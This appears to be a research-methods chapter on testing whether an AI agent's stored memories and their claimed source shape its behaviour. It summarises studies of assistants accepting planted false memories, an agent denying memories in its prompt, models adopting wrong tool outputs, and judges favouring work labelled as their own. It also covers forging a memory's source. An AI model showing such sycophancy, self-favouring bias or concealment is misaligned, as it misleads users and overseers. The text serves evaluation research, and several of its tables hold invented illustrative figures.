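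A single pair of events can't show that Wren's past matters in general, because something peculiar to invoices or calendars might explain the result. The experimenter needs several pairs about different parts of the job, such as drug orders and missed calls, and should treat each pair as one observation, as He and Yu plan to. With the sign-flip test, five pairs with effects in the same direction give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, and six give 2/64, or 0.031. She therefore needs at least six pairs to get below the usual 5% threshold, no matter how many times she runs each one.

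## Contradicting the history

In a contradiction test, the experimenter keeps the agent's history, adds a second source that disagrees with it, and records which of the two the agent's behaviour follows. The second source can be a person, such as Dr Hale insisting that nobody paid twice in March, or the persona file, if it describes a quick and confident assistant while the diary describes a careful one. When the experimenter instead swaps one history for another, she tries to keep everything else in the prompt consistent with the new history.

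### When a person disputes the record

A full test has four conditions, because a person can say that an event did or didn't happen, and the event can be in the record or not.

| | Dr Hale affirms the event | Dr Hale denies the event |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | "You billed forty clients twice in March." Wren should agree. | "We've never billed anyone twice." Wren should correct her. |
| Not in the record | "You lost the vaccine order in August." Wren should say it has no record of this. | "We've never lost a vaccine order." Wren has no reason to object. |

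The false-premise questions in the Situated Identity Test belong in the lower-left cell. This is the obvious cell to test, because users don't want an assistant to apologise for losing an order it never handled. But an agent can score well there by rejecting most claims about its past, whether or not they are true. Suppose Wren rejects 90% of the invented events that Dr Hale affirms and 70% of the real ones. Its rejection rates for the two differ by only 20 points. An agent that replied "I don't remember that" to everything would reject every invented event without using its memory.

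The denials test for a different fault, which is agreeing with whatever Dr Hale says. An agent with this fault gets two of the four cells right. The next table shows the percentage of the time that each of four invented agents treats the event as having happened.

| Agent | Recorded, affirmed | Recorded, denied | Unrecorded, affirmed | Unrecorded, denied | Effect of the record | Effect of the speaker |
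|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its record | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Agrees with the speaker | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never remembers anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixes the two | 96 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 58 | 34 |

The effect of the record is the average difference between recorded and unrecorded events. For the last agent, that is the average of 96 − 36 and 60 − 4, or 58 points. The effect of the speaker is the average difference between affirmed and denied events. For the same agent, that is the average of 96 − 60 and 36 − 4, or 34 points.

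Invented events may also be easier to reject because they sound less likely than real ones. An experiment can control for this by using two versions of Wren with the same profile but different diaries. "You overwrote the calendar in March" is true for the Wren with the calendar diary and false for the Wren with the invoice diary, while "You billed forty clients twice" is true only for the Wren with the invoice diary. Each sentence is then used once as a real event and once as an invented one, so differences in plausibility between sentences don't affect the comparison. The diaries should also rule out the invented events, for instance by recording that every order in August arrived. Otherwise Wren could reasonably believe Dr Hale about something it never wrote down.

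These replies are all statements about the past. To find out whether a denial changes what Wren does, Dr Hale can say "We've never billed anyone twice" and then ask for the October invoices, while the experimenter reads the tool log. Wren might politely agree with her and still check the ledger, or correct her and skip the check. A drop in ledger checks would not prove that Wren had stopped relying on the March entry, because the denial also reassures it that billing is going well. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison run with an equally reassuring sentence that doesn't contradict the diary, such as "The accountant was very happy with our billing last month."

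### Assistants that accept invented memories

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested the lower-left cell with memories about users. They took long two-person conversations from LoCoMo, a public dataset, and treated one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model wrote plausible but false variants of the user's memories, then wrote questions to test whether an assistant would endorse them. People reviewed the resulting 200 items. Another model scored each answer from 0 (full acceptance of the false memory) to 1 (complete resistance).

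The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100. The assistant had no memory in the second column, received passages retrieved from the old conversations in the third, and used dedicated memory systems in the last three.

| Model | No memory | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
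| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 26.8 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 22.5 |

Assistants with a memory scored lower on rejecting invented events than those without one in all 16 comparisons, although having a record to check claims against should make such events easier to reject. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to sycophancy, and they found more deferential wording in the replies of assistants with a memory.

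There are at least two other explanations. An assistant without a memory may answer many such questions by saying that it can't recall earlier conversations. This answer scores high for resistance, but the same assistant would reject the user's real memories too. Much of GPT-4o-mini's fall from 68.5 could come from no longer answering this way. The false events were also variants of real ones, so retrieval may have supplied a similar true event that made the false one look familiar. *OP-Bench* has no matching questions about true events, so its scores can't show how well any of these assistants tells true events from false ones.

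Hu and colleagues also measured attention, which is how much weight a model gives each part of its prompt. After adjusting for length, they found that retrieved memories received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's question, yet the assistants often went along with the user's false version. An experimenter therefore can't tell from attention which of two conflicting sources will determine the answer.

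The models tested are older, and the memories concern the user's life, not the agent's own. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would be more likely to defend its own record or to apologise for a mistake it never made.

### An agent that denied its own memories

An agent can deny having any memory of earlier conversations even when those memories are in its prompt. One operator of a long-running agent, who stores the full text of every call to the model, reported a case from August 2026. The operator mentioned having finished a course, and the agent answered that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. Its prompt contained the operator's sentence about the course from six days before, in a block of earlier conversation turns with the speakers marked. The next day, without being asked, the agent referred to its retrieved memories as things the two had discussed.

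A text search found one such denial in 88 calls that contained memories (1.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 6%), but it may have missed denials worded differently. The model may have overlooked the memory block at the end of a long prompt, produced a stock phrase, or not counted supplied text as something it remembered. The operator also considered deliberate concealment, but could not distinguish among the four explanations.

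The same agent also accepted a false record as its own memory. On the morning of the denial, its logging software had recorded a refusal that never took place, and the agent added details to the entry. An agent that always follows its record would have made the same mistake. This is one operator's account of one system, which the operator also built.

The operator then ran a controlled study on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a false record in the prompt. In an exploratory round, the record shifted the model's answer towards the one it supported in 273 of 300 items, but reversed the answer only where the model had not too strongly favoured the opposite one. In a second round, the operator registered the analysis in advance and kept the record identical while changing a set of rules beside it to agree or conflict with the record. The record again shifted the answers on average, but had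 no such effect on two of the eight rules, where the model already strongly favoured one answer. The study concerns rules rather than events in a life, but it suggests that whether a record determines the model's answer depends partly on what the model would have answered without it.

### Fifty linked questions

An interviewer can let an agent contradict itself instead of contradicting it. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) adapted an interrogation method in which each question builds on the previous answers. A language model interviewed 63 people and eight groups of ten persona agents. It asked each of them ten questions about age, work, family and similar matters, then 40 follow-up questions, then the first ten again.

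The follow-ups can expose contradictions that a simple comparison with a profile would miss. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in October 2004, and then gave June 2018 as the date of their marriage.

Kim and colleagues calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

- Internal consistency combines the share of answers that don't contradict earlier ones with the share that actually answer the question.
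- External consistency combines the share of checkable claims that a web search did not refute with the share of turns that contained a checkable claim.
- Retest consistency is the share of the first ten questions that received the same answer at the end.

The first two scores use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either part is low. An agent that never contradicts itself but answers only a fifth of the questions gets 2 × 1 × 0.2/1.2, or 0.33.

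| Group | Free of contradiction | Answers the question | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
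| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched people on all three scores, though Character.ai scored higher than people on external consistency and two groups scored slightly higher on retest. But in the second column, five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. They scored lower on internal consistency because they avoided questions or gave irrelevant answers. The retest score for people is lower than it should be, because replies such as "I already answered that" counted as inconsistent.

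*PICON* treats each agent as a black box and does not check its stored record, so its internal score measures whether the agent's answers agree with one another. An agent that made up a life during the conversation and kept to it would score well. The agent also has the whole conversation in its prompt, so at the end it can copy an answer it gave at the start.

When Kim and colleagues asked the first ten questions again in a new conversation, the five groups that ran on Gemini 3 Flash still gave the same answers 79% to 92% of the time. They could not have copied those answers from the earlier conversation, so most of this stability must come from the persona material or the model's defaults. Although these groups shared a model, their internal consistency ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so the text and software that defined each persona made a large difference.

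A smaller experiment suggests that the breadth of the profile may matter. Kim and colleagues took one persona from each group and devoted each interview to a single topic. The Twin 2K 500 persona, which had an internal score of 0.63 in the ordinary interview, scored 0.18 on its current activity, 0.11 on its occupation and 0.88 on its education. The Nemotron persona, which had a broader profile, scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on all three topics. With one persona per group, this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that agents answer consistently when their profile contains the answer and evade or improvise when it doesn't.

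Consistency under questioning can thus come from a good profile as well as from a history. If Wren answers fifty questions consistently, the experimenter should put the same questions to a version of Wren with only the profile and to one with a fabricated diary. If both do equally well, Wren's consistency is no evidence that its own past contributes anything.

### When the memory and the persona description disagree

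In the second kind of contradiction test, the agent's persona description specifies one character and its stored memory shows another. Unlike Paul, which lost its persona prompt, this agent has both. Nobody in the conversation disputes anything.

Alisch and colleagues ran the fullest version of this test in a simulated society. Fifty agents, all running on the open model Qwen3.5-122B, posted and sent messages on three invented social platforms and wrote their own memories. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one run. They saved the agents' states at intervals and later gave copies of the agents 40 tasks that produce 105 measures of personality and behaviour. They then measured how far each copy was from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the farthest that the authoritarian agent ever got.

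Crossing two persona prompts with two memories gives four combinations:

| | Ordinary agent's memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona prompt | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian memory moved it by 0.417, and giving it the authoritarian prompt moved it by 0.380. Neither source overrode the other. The memory had slightly more influence, by 0.037 (90% interval 0.011 to 0.063).

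The first analysis used a single pair of agents at nine or ten checkpoints in the same run, and found no clear difference between the two swaps. Alisch and colleagues estimated that ten checkpoints gave about as much information as seven independent observations, because an agent's memory at one checkpoint contains much of what it held at the one before. The figures in the table come from twenty pairs, each counted once. This is better evidence, but all twenty pairs include the same authoritarian agent. A donor with a less extreme persona or a duller memory might give a different balance.

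A weakness of the scale is that it measures how far a copy is from ordinary agents, and a copy merely confused by two conflicting descriptions would also be far from them. However, Alisch and colleagues report that the mixed agents lie between the two originals in a plot of the main dimensions of variation, which makes confusion a less likely explanation.

The scores had a standard deviation of 0.075 when twenty different ordinary memories were paired with the one authoritarian prompt, and 0.043 when twenty different ordinary prompts were paired with the one authoritarian memory. Differences between ordinary agents' memories therefore seem to have affected behaviour more than differences between their persona prompts, whether through the events the memories recorded or through their authors' voices.

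The researchers then swapped the states of an authoritarian agent and an ordinary one, kept their persona prompts in place, and restarted the simulated society. The authoritarian agent had gone silent by the end of the original run. The ordinary agent, given that state, took no action on any platform for 24 hours, whereas an unaltered copy of it took 49 actions. The authoritarian agent took 4 actions with the ordinary agent's state, up from none before the swap.

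Another exchange involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. The account that received Leonard's state sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 when the researchers left it alone. Leonard's regular contact, Mary, stopped writing to his old account and sent 30 messages to the new one.

The experiment does not fully support Alisch and colleagues' conclusion that the agents disregarded their persona prompts. Given a state that had produced 49 actions under its original prompt, the authoritarian agent took 4, so either the prompt still mattered or the agent varied a great deal from run to run. The exchange also moved the conversation history along with the memory, and an agent whose prompt contains many of its own earlier turns, all ending in silence, may simply continue the pattern. The results also come from single 24-hour runs.

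### Restoring an old self-description

Memory and description also conflict in an experiment from *Layered Mutability*, which replaces an agent's original, careful self-description with a decisive one for a period, then restores the original. GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model, gave advice on five problems: an urgent security patch, an odd payment, a possible data breach, a vague contract clause and a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7.

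| Description in the prompt | Stored memory | Decisive manner | Fit with the description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | From the edited period | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From the edited period | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edited description raised the decisiveness score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the original description was restored. *Layered Mutability* reports this as a ratio of 0.68 (3.4/5). The four rows also form a complete two-by-two comparison of description and memory. The memory added 3.4 points under the original description and none under the edited one, where the score was already at the top of the scale.

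The memory clearly changed the answers, but its content makes the result hard to interpret. During the edited period, one user had written "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that has this in its memory and answers quickly is following a standing request, and would do so even if another agent had received the message. Testing whether the agent's own past had made it hasty would require memories of hasty conduct without any such request. The sample is also small, since every average is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each of five tasks were scored once.

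A second experiment in *Layered Mutability* used 50 short technical questions and answers as memories, which the experimenter had written and which were unrelated to the change of character. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten questions about workplace security three times per condition. Instead of using a judge, the experimenter measured how far each answer was in meaning from the one the same model gave with the original description and no memory.

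| Description and memory | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, with memory | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Restoring the description seems to have had little effect, since the last row is about as high as the first. But the memories contained nothing decisive or hasty that could have sustained the new character. The paper acknowledges that any added text might shift answers this much, and that the experiment can't distinguish that effect from a lasting change. The experimenter compared the baseline answer only with itself, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much two answers to the same prompt would differ by chance.

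The length of the answers suggests one way irrelevant memories can affect behaviour. With the original description, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters without memory and 575 with the 50 short exchanges, probably because the model copied the brevity of the exchanges. An owner whose agent went from careful to curt answers after a few weeks might blame the events recorded in its memory when the cause was the format of the records.

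The experimenter plans a larger study of 2,700 answers, which includes a control with inert text of the same length.

### Reading the outcome

Suppose the experimenter gives Wren a persona file describing either a careful or a quick assistant, and a diary showing either careful or quick conduct. The table shows invented percentages for how often Wren would open the ledger under three simple patterns.

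| Persona file | Diary | If the memory wins | If the description wins | If they blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Careful | Quick | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Quick | Careful | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Quick | Quick | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If Wren follows the diary even when an explicit description contradicts it, that is strong evidence that the diary affects Wren's behaviour. A fabricated diary about a different mistake might override the description just as easily, so this result alone would not show that the effect is specific to Wren's history.

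If Wren follows the description where it contradicts the diary, the diary has less influence than the persona file on that matter, but it could still control habits that the persona file doesn't mention. For example, "quick and confident" doesn't specify whether Wren sends Dr Hale a test invoice first, so that habit might survive under either persona file. An experimenter who measured only ledger checks would miss it.

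Even when an agent's behaviour seems to blend its persona prompt and its history, each may fully control a different part of that behaviour, which is hard to see in an overall average. In the restarted society, Alisch and colleagues placed each altered agent on a scale from its own usual behaviour, at 0, to the donor's, at 1. For the choice between private messages and public posts, agents with a donor's memory and conversation history averaged 0.93, and agents with only a donor's persona prompt averaged 0.13. For the number of actions, both groups averaged 0.54. The groups had four agents and two agents respectively, so these results illustrate the possibility more than they establish it.

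Wren may also follow whatever it read last. In an OpenClaw prompt, the persona file and the curated memory come before the conversation, so Dr Hale's denial always comes after the March entry. To test this, the experimenter can let Dr Hale deny the double payments and then have Wren open its memory file with a tool, which puts the record after the denial. If Wren gave way to the denial before but now sides with the record, its answer depended on the order of the text. The experimenter can reverse the order of the persona file and the diary in the same way.

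If Wren sides with Dr Hale in either order, it may be deferring to her because she is its user. In that case, an identically worded denial in an unsigned note would have less effect.

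## Changing who the memory is said to come from

Comparing Dr Hale's denial with an unsigned note in the same words is a small provenance test, because only the stated source changes. The experimenter can also vary the stated source of the March entry, attributing it to Wren, to the previous assistant, to Dr Hale, to the logging software or to a researcher who made it up.

Replacing a history shows whether its content matters. A provenance test keeps the content and changes only whom it is attributed to, which shows whether it matters that the past is the agent's own. If Wren checks the ledger just as often when the March entry is attributed to its predecessor, the entry is probably working as a warning about the office, which any assistant might heed. The argument that identical prompts produce identical behaviour doesn't rule out an effect of attribution, because changing the attribution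 changes the prompt.

### Label, role and confidence

Three features of a prompt can indicate where a memory came from or how far to trust it, and they often change together:

- The label is the wording that names a source, such as "you wrote this" or "the previous assistant wrote this".
- The message role is the slot that carries the text. Chat interfaces mark each message as coming from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool.
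- The confidence of the wording is the difference between "forty clients paid twice" and "I think some clients may have paid twice".

Suppose the system prompt in one run includes a diary entry in which Wren describes the double payments with certainty, and in another run Dr Hale mentions them hesitantly in a chat message. If Wren checks the ledger less often in the second run, the reason could be the change in who reports the payments, how certain they sound, or where the report appears.

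*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes claimed provenance (the origin stated in the text) and role-based provenance (the text's position in the conversation format) from authenticated provenance, which something outside the text establishes. For example, a tool could attach a cryptographic code to its output, and a program could check the code before the model reads anything. Without such a check, anyone who can write to the memory can claim any source for it. This is a security problem for owners, but it lets an experimenter present an invented history as the agent's own.

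Changing the label on a first-person entry changes both who wrote it and whom it describes. If "I sent the March invoices without opening the ledger" is attributed to the previous assistant instead of Wren, the mistake becomes the previous assistant's. To vary only the writer, the experimenter can use a third-person entry, such as "Wren sent the March invoices without opening the ledger", and attribute it to either Wren or Dr Hale.

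### Errors in a model's own reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to point out an error that seems to come from another source. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning on an arithmetic or logic problem. For each of 12 combinations of model and task, they kept 30 problems on which the model had carried on without correcting the step.

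In the baseline condition, they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they first added an exact copy of the wrong claim as a user message, a calculator's output, or a system message in a block labelled "memory". Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the percentage that did for five of the combinations.

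| Model and task | Audit request only | Copy from the user | Copy from a tool | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

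In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source raised the correction rate by a statistically significant amount. The largest increase for each of those ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points. The two exceptions had high baselines, which left less room for improvement.

These conditions all left the original error in the model's reasoning and added a second copy of the claim, so repetition alone might have drawn attention to the error. Chen and colleagues checked this on Qwen's arithmetic problems by placing the second copy in the model's own reasoning too. The correction rate was then 23.3%, compared with 70.0% when the second copy was in the memory block (95% interval for the difference, 27 to 67 points). This comparison is the study's closest to a clean provenance test, because both versions contain the same claim twice in matched positions.

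Chen and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to message role, but another of their controls suggests that the label contributed more. The claim was corrected 30.0% of the time in a system message with a nonsense label, no more often than with brackets or a tag and no role (33.3% to 40.0%). The rate was 63.3% with the label "retrieved" and 50.0% with "note".

The source also affected the final answers much less than it affected what the models wrote about the error. Qwen reached the right answer in 76.7% of baseline runs and 80.0% of runs with the memory block. Llama's rate fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, though with 30 problems that drop could be chance. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake. Likewise, a label on Wren's diary could change what Wren writes about March without changing how it uses the ledger.

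*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry. It tested 14 models without extended reasoning and found a "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that models corrected errors attributed to the user but missed identical errors attributed to themselves. The paper traced this to a direction in the models' internal representations that corresponds to conversational role. Shifting the representations along that direction made the models correct more errors, and training on examples of error correction reduced the blind spot.

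Chen and colleagues counted a memory block as an outside source in their experiment, and a persona history such as Wren's diary reaches the model in much the same form. Calling the diary "your own memory" may therefore not make the model treat it like a thought from the current task.

The surrounding instructions also matter. On problems that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory block as true raised the rate for claims in that block to 70%. If the diary is introduced as a reliable record, the experimenter should keep that introduction the same under every label.

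### Tools, users and the model's own statements

Kawada and Kellis measured how often a model adopts a wrong answer that appears either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, but a calculator returns 137.

All nine models in the main arithmetic experiment adopted wrong values more readily from the tool than from the user. Putting the value in the user's sentence reduced the odds of adoption by a factor of about 3 in the least affected model and about 107 in the most affected. The name of the tool mattered little. Within the user's message, "my calculator showed" produced more adoption than "I believe the answer is" in all nine models, but these phrases differ in both the claimed source and the confidence expressed. Hedged reports of a calculation fell between the two in eight of the nine models, so confidence probably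 accounts for some of the difference.

The source also changed how much the models relied on their own initial leanings. Before showing a value, Kawada and Kellis measured how probable the model already found it. They then fitted

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + push from the message

where the odds compare the proposed value with the correct one. If w is 1, the model keeps its initial leaning in full, and if w is 0, it discards it. For Gemma-4-E4B, w was 0.60 when the value came from the user and 0.00 when it came from the tool. Suppose the model initially finds the proposed value 100 times less probable than the correct one. With the user's message, this leaning still counts against the value by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. With the tool's message it doesn't count at all. The weight was lower for tools in all nine models.

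If something similar happens with memories, a source label could change how much Wren relies on its ordinary habits, as well as how much it trusts the March entry. This is a guess, because Kawada and Kellis tested problems with correct answers, not habits.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, started from a case closer to an agent's diary, in which an agent writes down an unchecked conclusion and a memory tool returns it days later looking like an official record. To test whether the message's form matters, Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code, allowed it to abstain, and planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation.

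| Study | Where the wrong code appeared | Replies that gave the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| Exploratory | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| Exploratory | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| Exploratory | A tool result with added notes, including "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| Replication | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| Replication | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
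| Same message | A tool result | 57 of 60 |
| Same message | Plain text beside a tool result | 60 of 60 |

Claude seemed to give its own earlier statement no weight, abstaining even in the 12 trials where that statement contained the correct code. But the user had told it to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result fulfilled that instruction. In the last study, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and Claude followed the plain text every time. The earlier gap may therefore have depended more on what the user told Claude to consult than on any special authority of tools. Bronder cautions that the last study does not show that the two forms are equivalent, since plain text was already at 100%.

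The added notes did not help Claude tell correct records from incorrect ones. It gave the wrong code about as often as it did with the bare tool result, and when the record was correct, it gave the right code in 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. The notes contained ten extra fields, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

An experiment on Wren should alternate labels within a run, because the rate for tool results halved between runs four days apart on a model with the same name, perhaps by chance. In a separate earlier run, Bronder gave Claude a reliable way to check the code, and Claude used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. Likewise, if opening the ledger is too easy, Wren may do it under every label, and the test will find no difference.

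### "Your own" against "another language model"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying ownership by label alone. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, a judge could not recognise its own prose. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

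The researchers first collected ratings without labels. For each judge, they paired selections it had made with selections by other models that it had rated about equally. They then showed the judge each selection again under two labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Each judge rated 40 pairs, three times per condition. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who really made the selection | Label: your own | Label: another model |
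|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.43 points, and actual authorship made no detectable difference. The second result is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier ratings. All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised their scores for work labelled "own" and lowered them for work labelled as the other model's, while others mainly did one or the other.

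Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

Wren might take a mistake more seriously if the diary presents it as its own rather than its predecessor's. But if models are lenient towards work they believe to be theirs, Wren might take its own mistake less seriously and check the ledger less often.

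### Why source labels sometimes make no difference

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of the source label. In the experiments, one agent sent a draft answer to a second agent, which also had the evidence needed to answer the question itself. Across five models and five benchmarks, the draft made the second agent abandon 297 of the 2,667 answers (11.1%) that it got right without the draft. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, it switched to the draft's wrong answer.

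They then presented the draft as a teammate's work, as an unverified tool output, or with no source. On two sets of questions, the stated source made no detectable difference to how often the agent abandoned correct answers. For two of the models, statistical tests put any difference within 5 percentage points. Another model abandoned too few answers for some of the comparisons to be informative, and one of the question sets was too small to establish equivalence. Reversing the draft's conclusion, by contrast, shifted accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations they tested.

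At least four differences could explain why this study disagrees with the others:

- Gong and colleagues compared outside sources with one another and never labelled the draft as the receiving agent's own. Kawada and Kellis also found that the names of outside tools mattered little.
- Their messages contained an argument as well as an answer. A bare value such as 137 gives a model little to go on except its source.
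- They counted complete changes from a right answer to a wrong one. A judge can move a rating by half a point without reversing its opinion.
- They changed the description of the message, whereas Kawada and Kellis also changed the role that carried it.

These results are all consistent with the idea that labels matter when they give the model new information about the claim, such as that it is the model's own or that somebody calculated it, and matter little when they swap one outside source for another. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied all four features on one task. A detailed diary entry is more like the drafts in Gong and colleagues' experiment than like a bare number, which is a reason to expect its label to have a modest effect.

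### Histories that have already lost their source

The stored text may have lost its original source before the experimenter adds a label. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) used constructed scenarios to test memory software that condenses conversations into facts. The software tended to turn tentative remarks into confident statements, and agents that later read those statements acted on them much as they would on established facts. The confidence of the wording affected the agents' decisions far more than the stated source did. Tentative wording generally made them more cautious, though models differed in which hedges they responded to.

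Suppose Dr Hale told Wren in March, "About forty clients may have paid twice, but the accountant is still looking into it." By October, Wren's memory might contain only "Forty clients paid twice." If the experimenter now adds "you observed this yourself", she is labelling a sentence that already leaves out that the number came from Dr Hale and that Dr Hale was unsure of it.

Before the test, she should therefore compare the stored entry with the log of the original session. She can also write confident and tentative versions of the entry and use both under every label. If Wren responds to the confident version under every label, the wording matters more than the stated owner. A separate "unverified" tag is a poor substitute for tentative wording, because in Kwon's scenarios agents often acted on the confident sentence beside it.

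### Telling an agent that its past is not its own

All of these experiments concern claims and judgements rather than autobiographies. A model can check a sum or reject a draft, but a story about March doesn't answer a request for the October invoices. The story can influence Wren as information about the practice, as an example of how Wren works, or as a reason to be careful. Labelling the story false removes the information, but Wren might still follow the example.

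None of these experiments told an agent that its life history was invented or belonged to another agent. To run that test on Wren, the experimenter would put the same entry in the same position and role, with one of three sentences above it:

- "You wrote this entry about your own work."
- "The assistant that had this job before you wrote this entry about its own work."
- "This entry is an invented example. The events in it did not happen."

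The last sentence avoids mentioning an experiment. If it said that a researcher had invented Wren's past as a test, Wren might become more careful because of the test. An experimenter who wants to mention a researcher needs a comparison in which the researcher tells Wren that the entry is genuine.

The labels might also change Wren's behaviour whatever the entry contains. Being told that it has taken over from another assistant could make Wren act like a cautious newcomer. Each label therefore also needs runs with a neutral entry of the same length, such as one about a routine afternoon answering the phone. The effect of the March event under a label is the difference in Wren's behaviour between the March entry and the neutral one. These figures are invented and assume 200 runs per cell.

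| Label | Opens the ledger, neutral entry | Opens the ledger, March entry | Effect of the March event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's own | 38% | 64% | 26 points |
| The previous assistant's | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| An invented example | 44% | 50% | 6 points |

The March event's effect is 20 points larger when it is labelled as Wren's own past than when it is labelled as an invented example, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 34. Wren therefore responds less to events that it has reason to think never happened. The difference between Wren's own past and its predecessor's is 6 points, with an interval from about −7 to 19, so the experimenter couldn't conclude whether ownership matters. But a predecessor's disaster also has a clear effect, so Wren doesn't need to regard the past as its own to learn from it.

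If the effect had stayed at 26 points under all three labels, the entry would probably be working as an example or a reminder, since even a false story would produce the habit. A further label attributing the entry to Dr Hale or to the logging software would need to be used with the version that names Wren, so that the mistake is still Wren's no matter who or what recorded it.

Asking Wren whether it believes the label is not a good substitute for these runs, because its answer may not match its behaviour. Kawada and Kellis report that models that had correctly rejected a proposed solution to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it arrived as evidence. Wren could likewise tell Dr Hale that its diary is fiction and then open the ledger because of what the diary contains.
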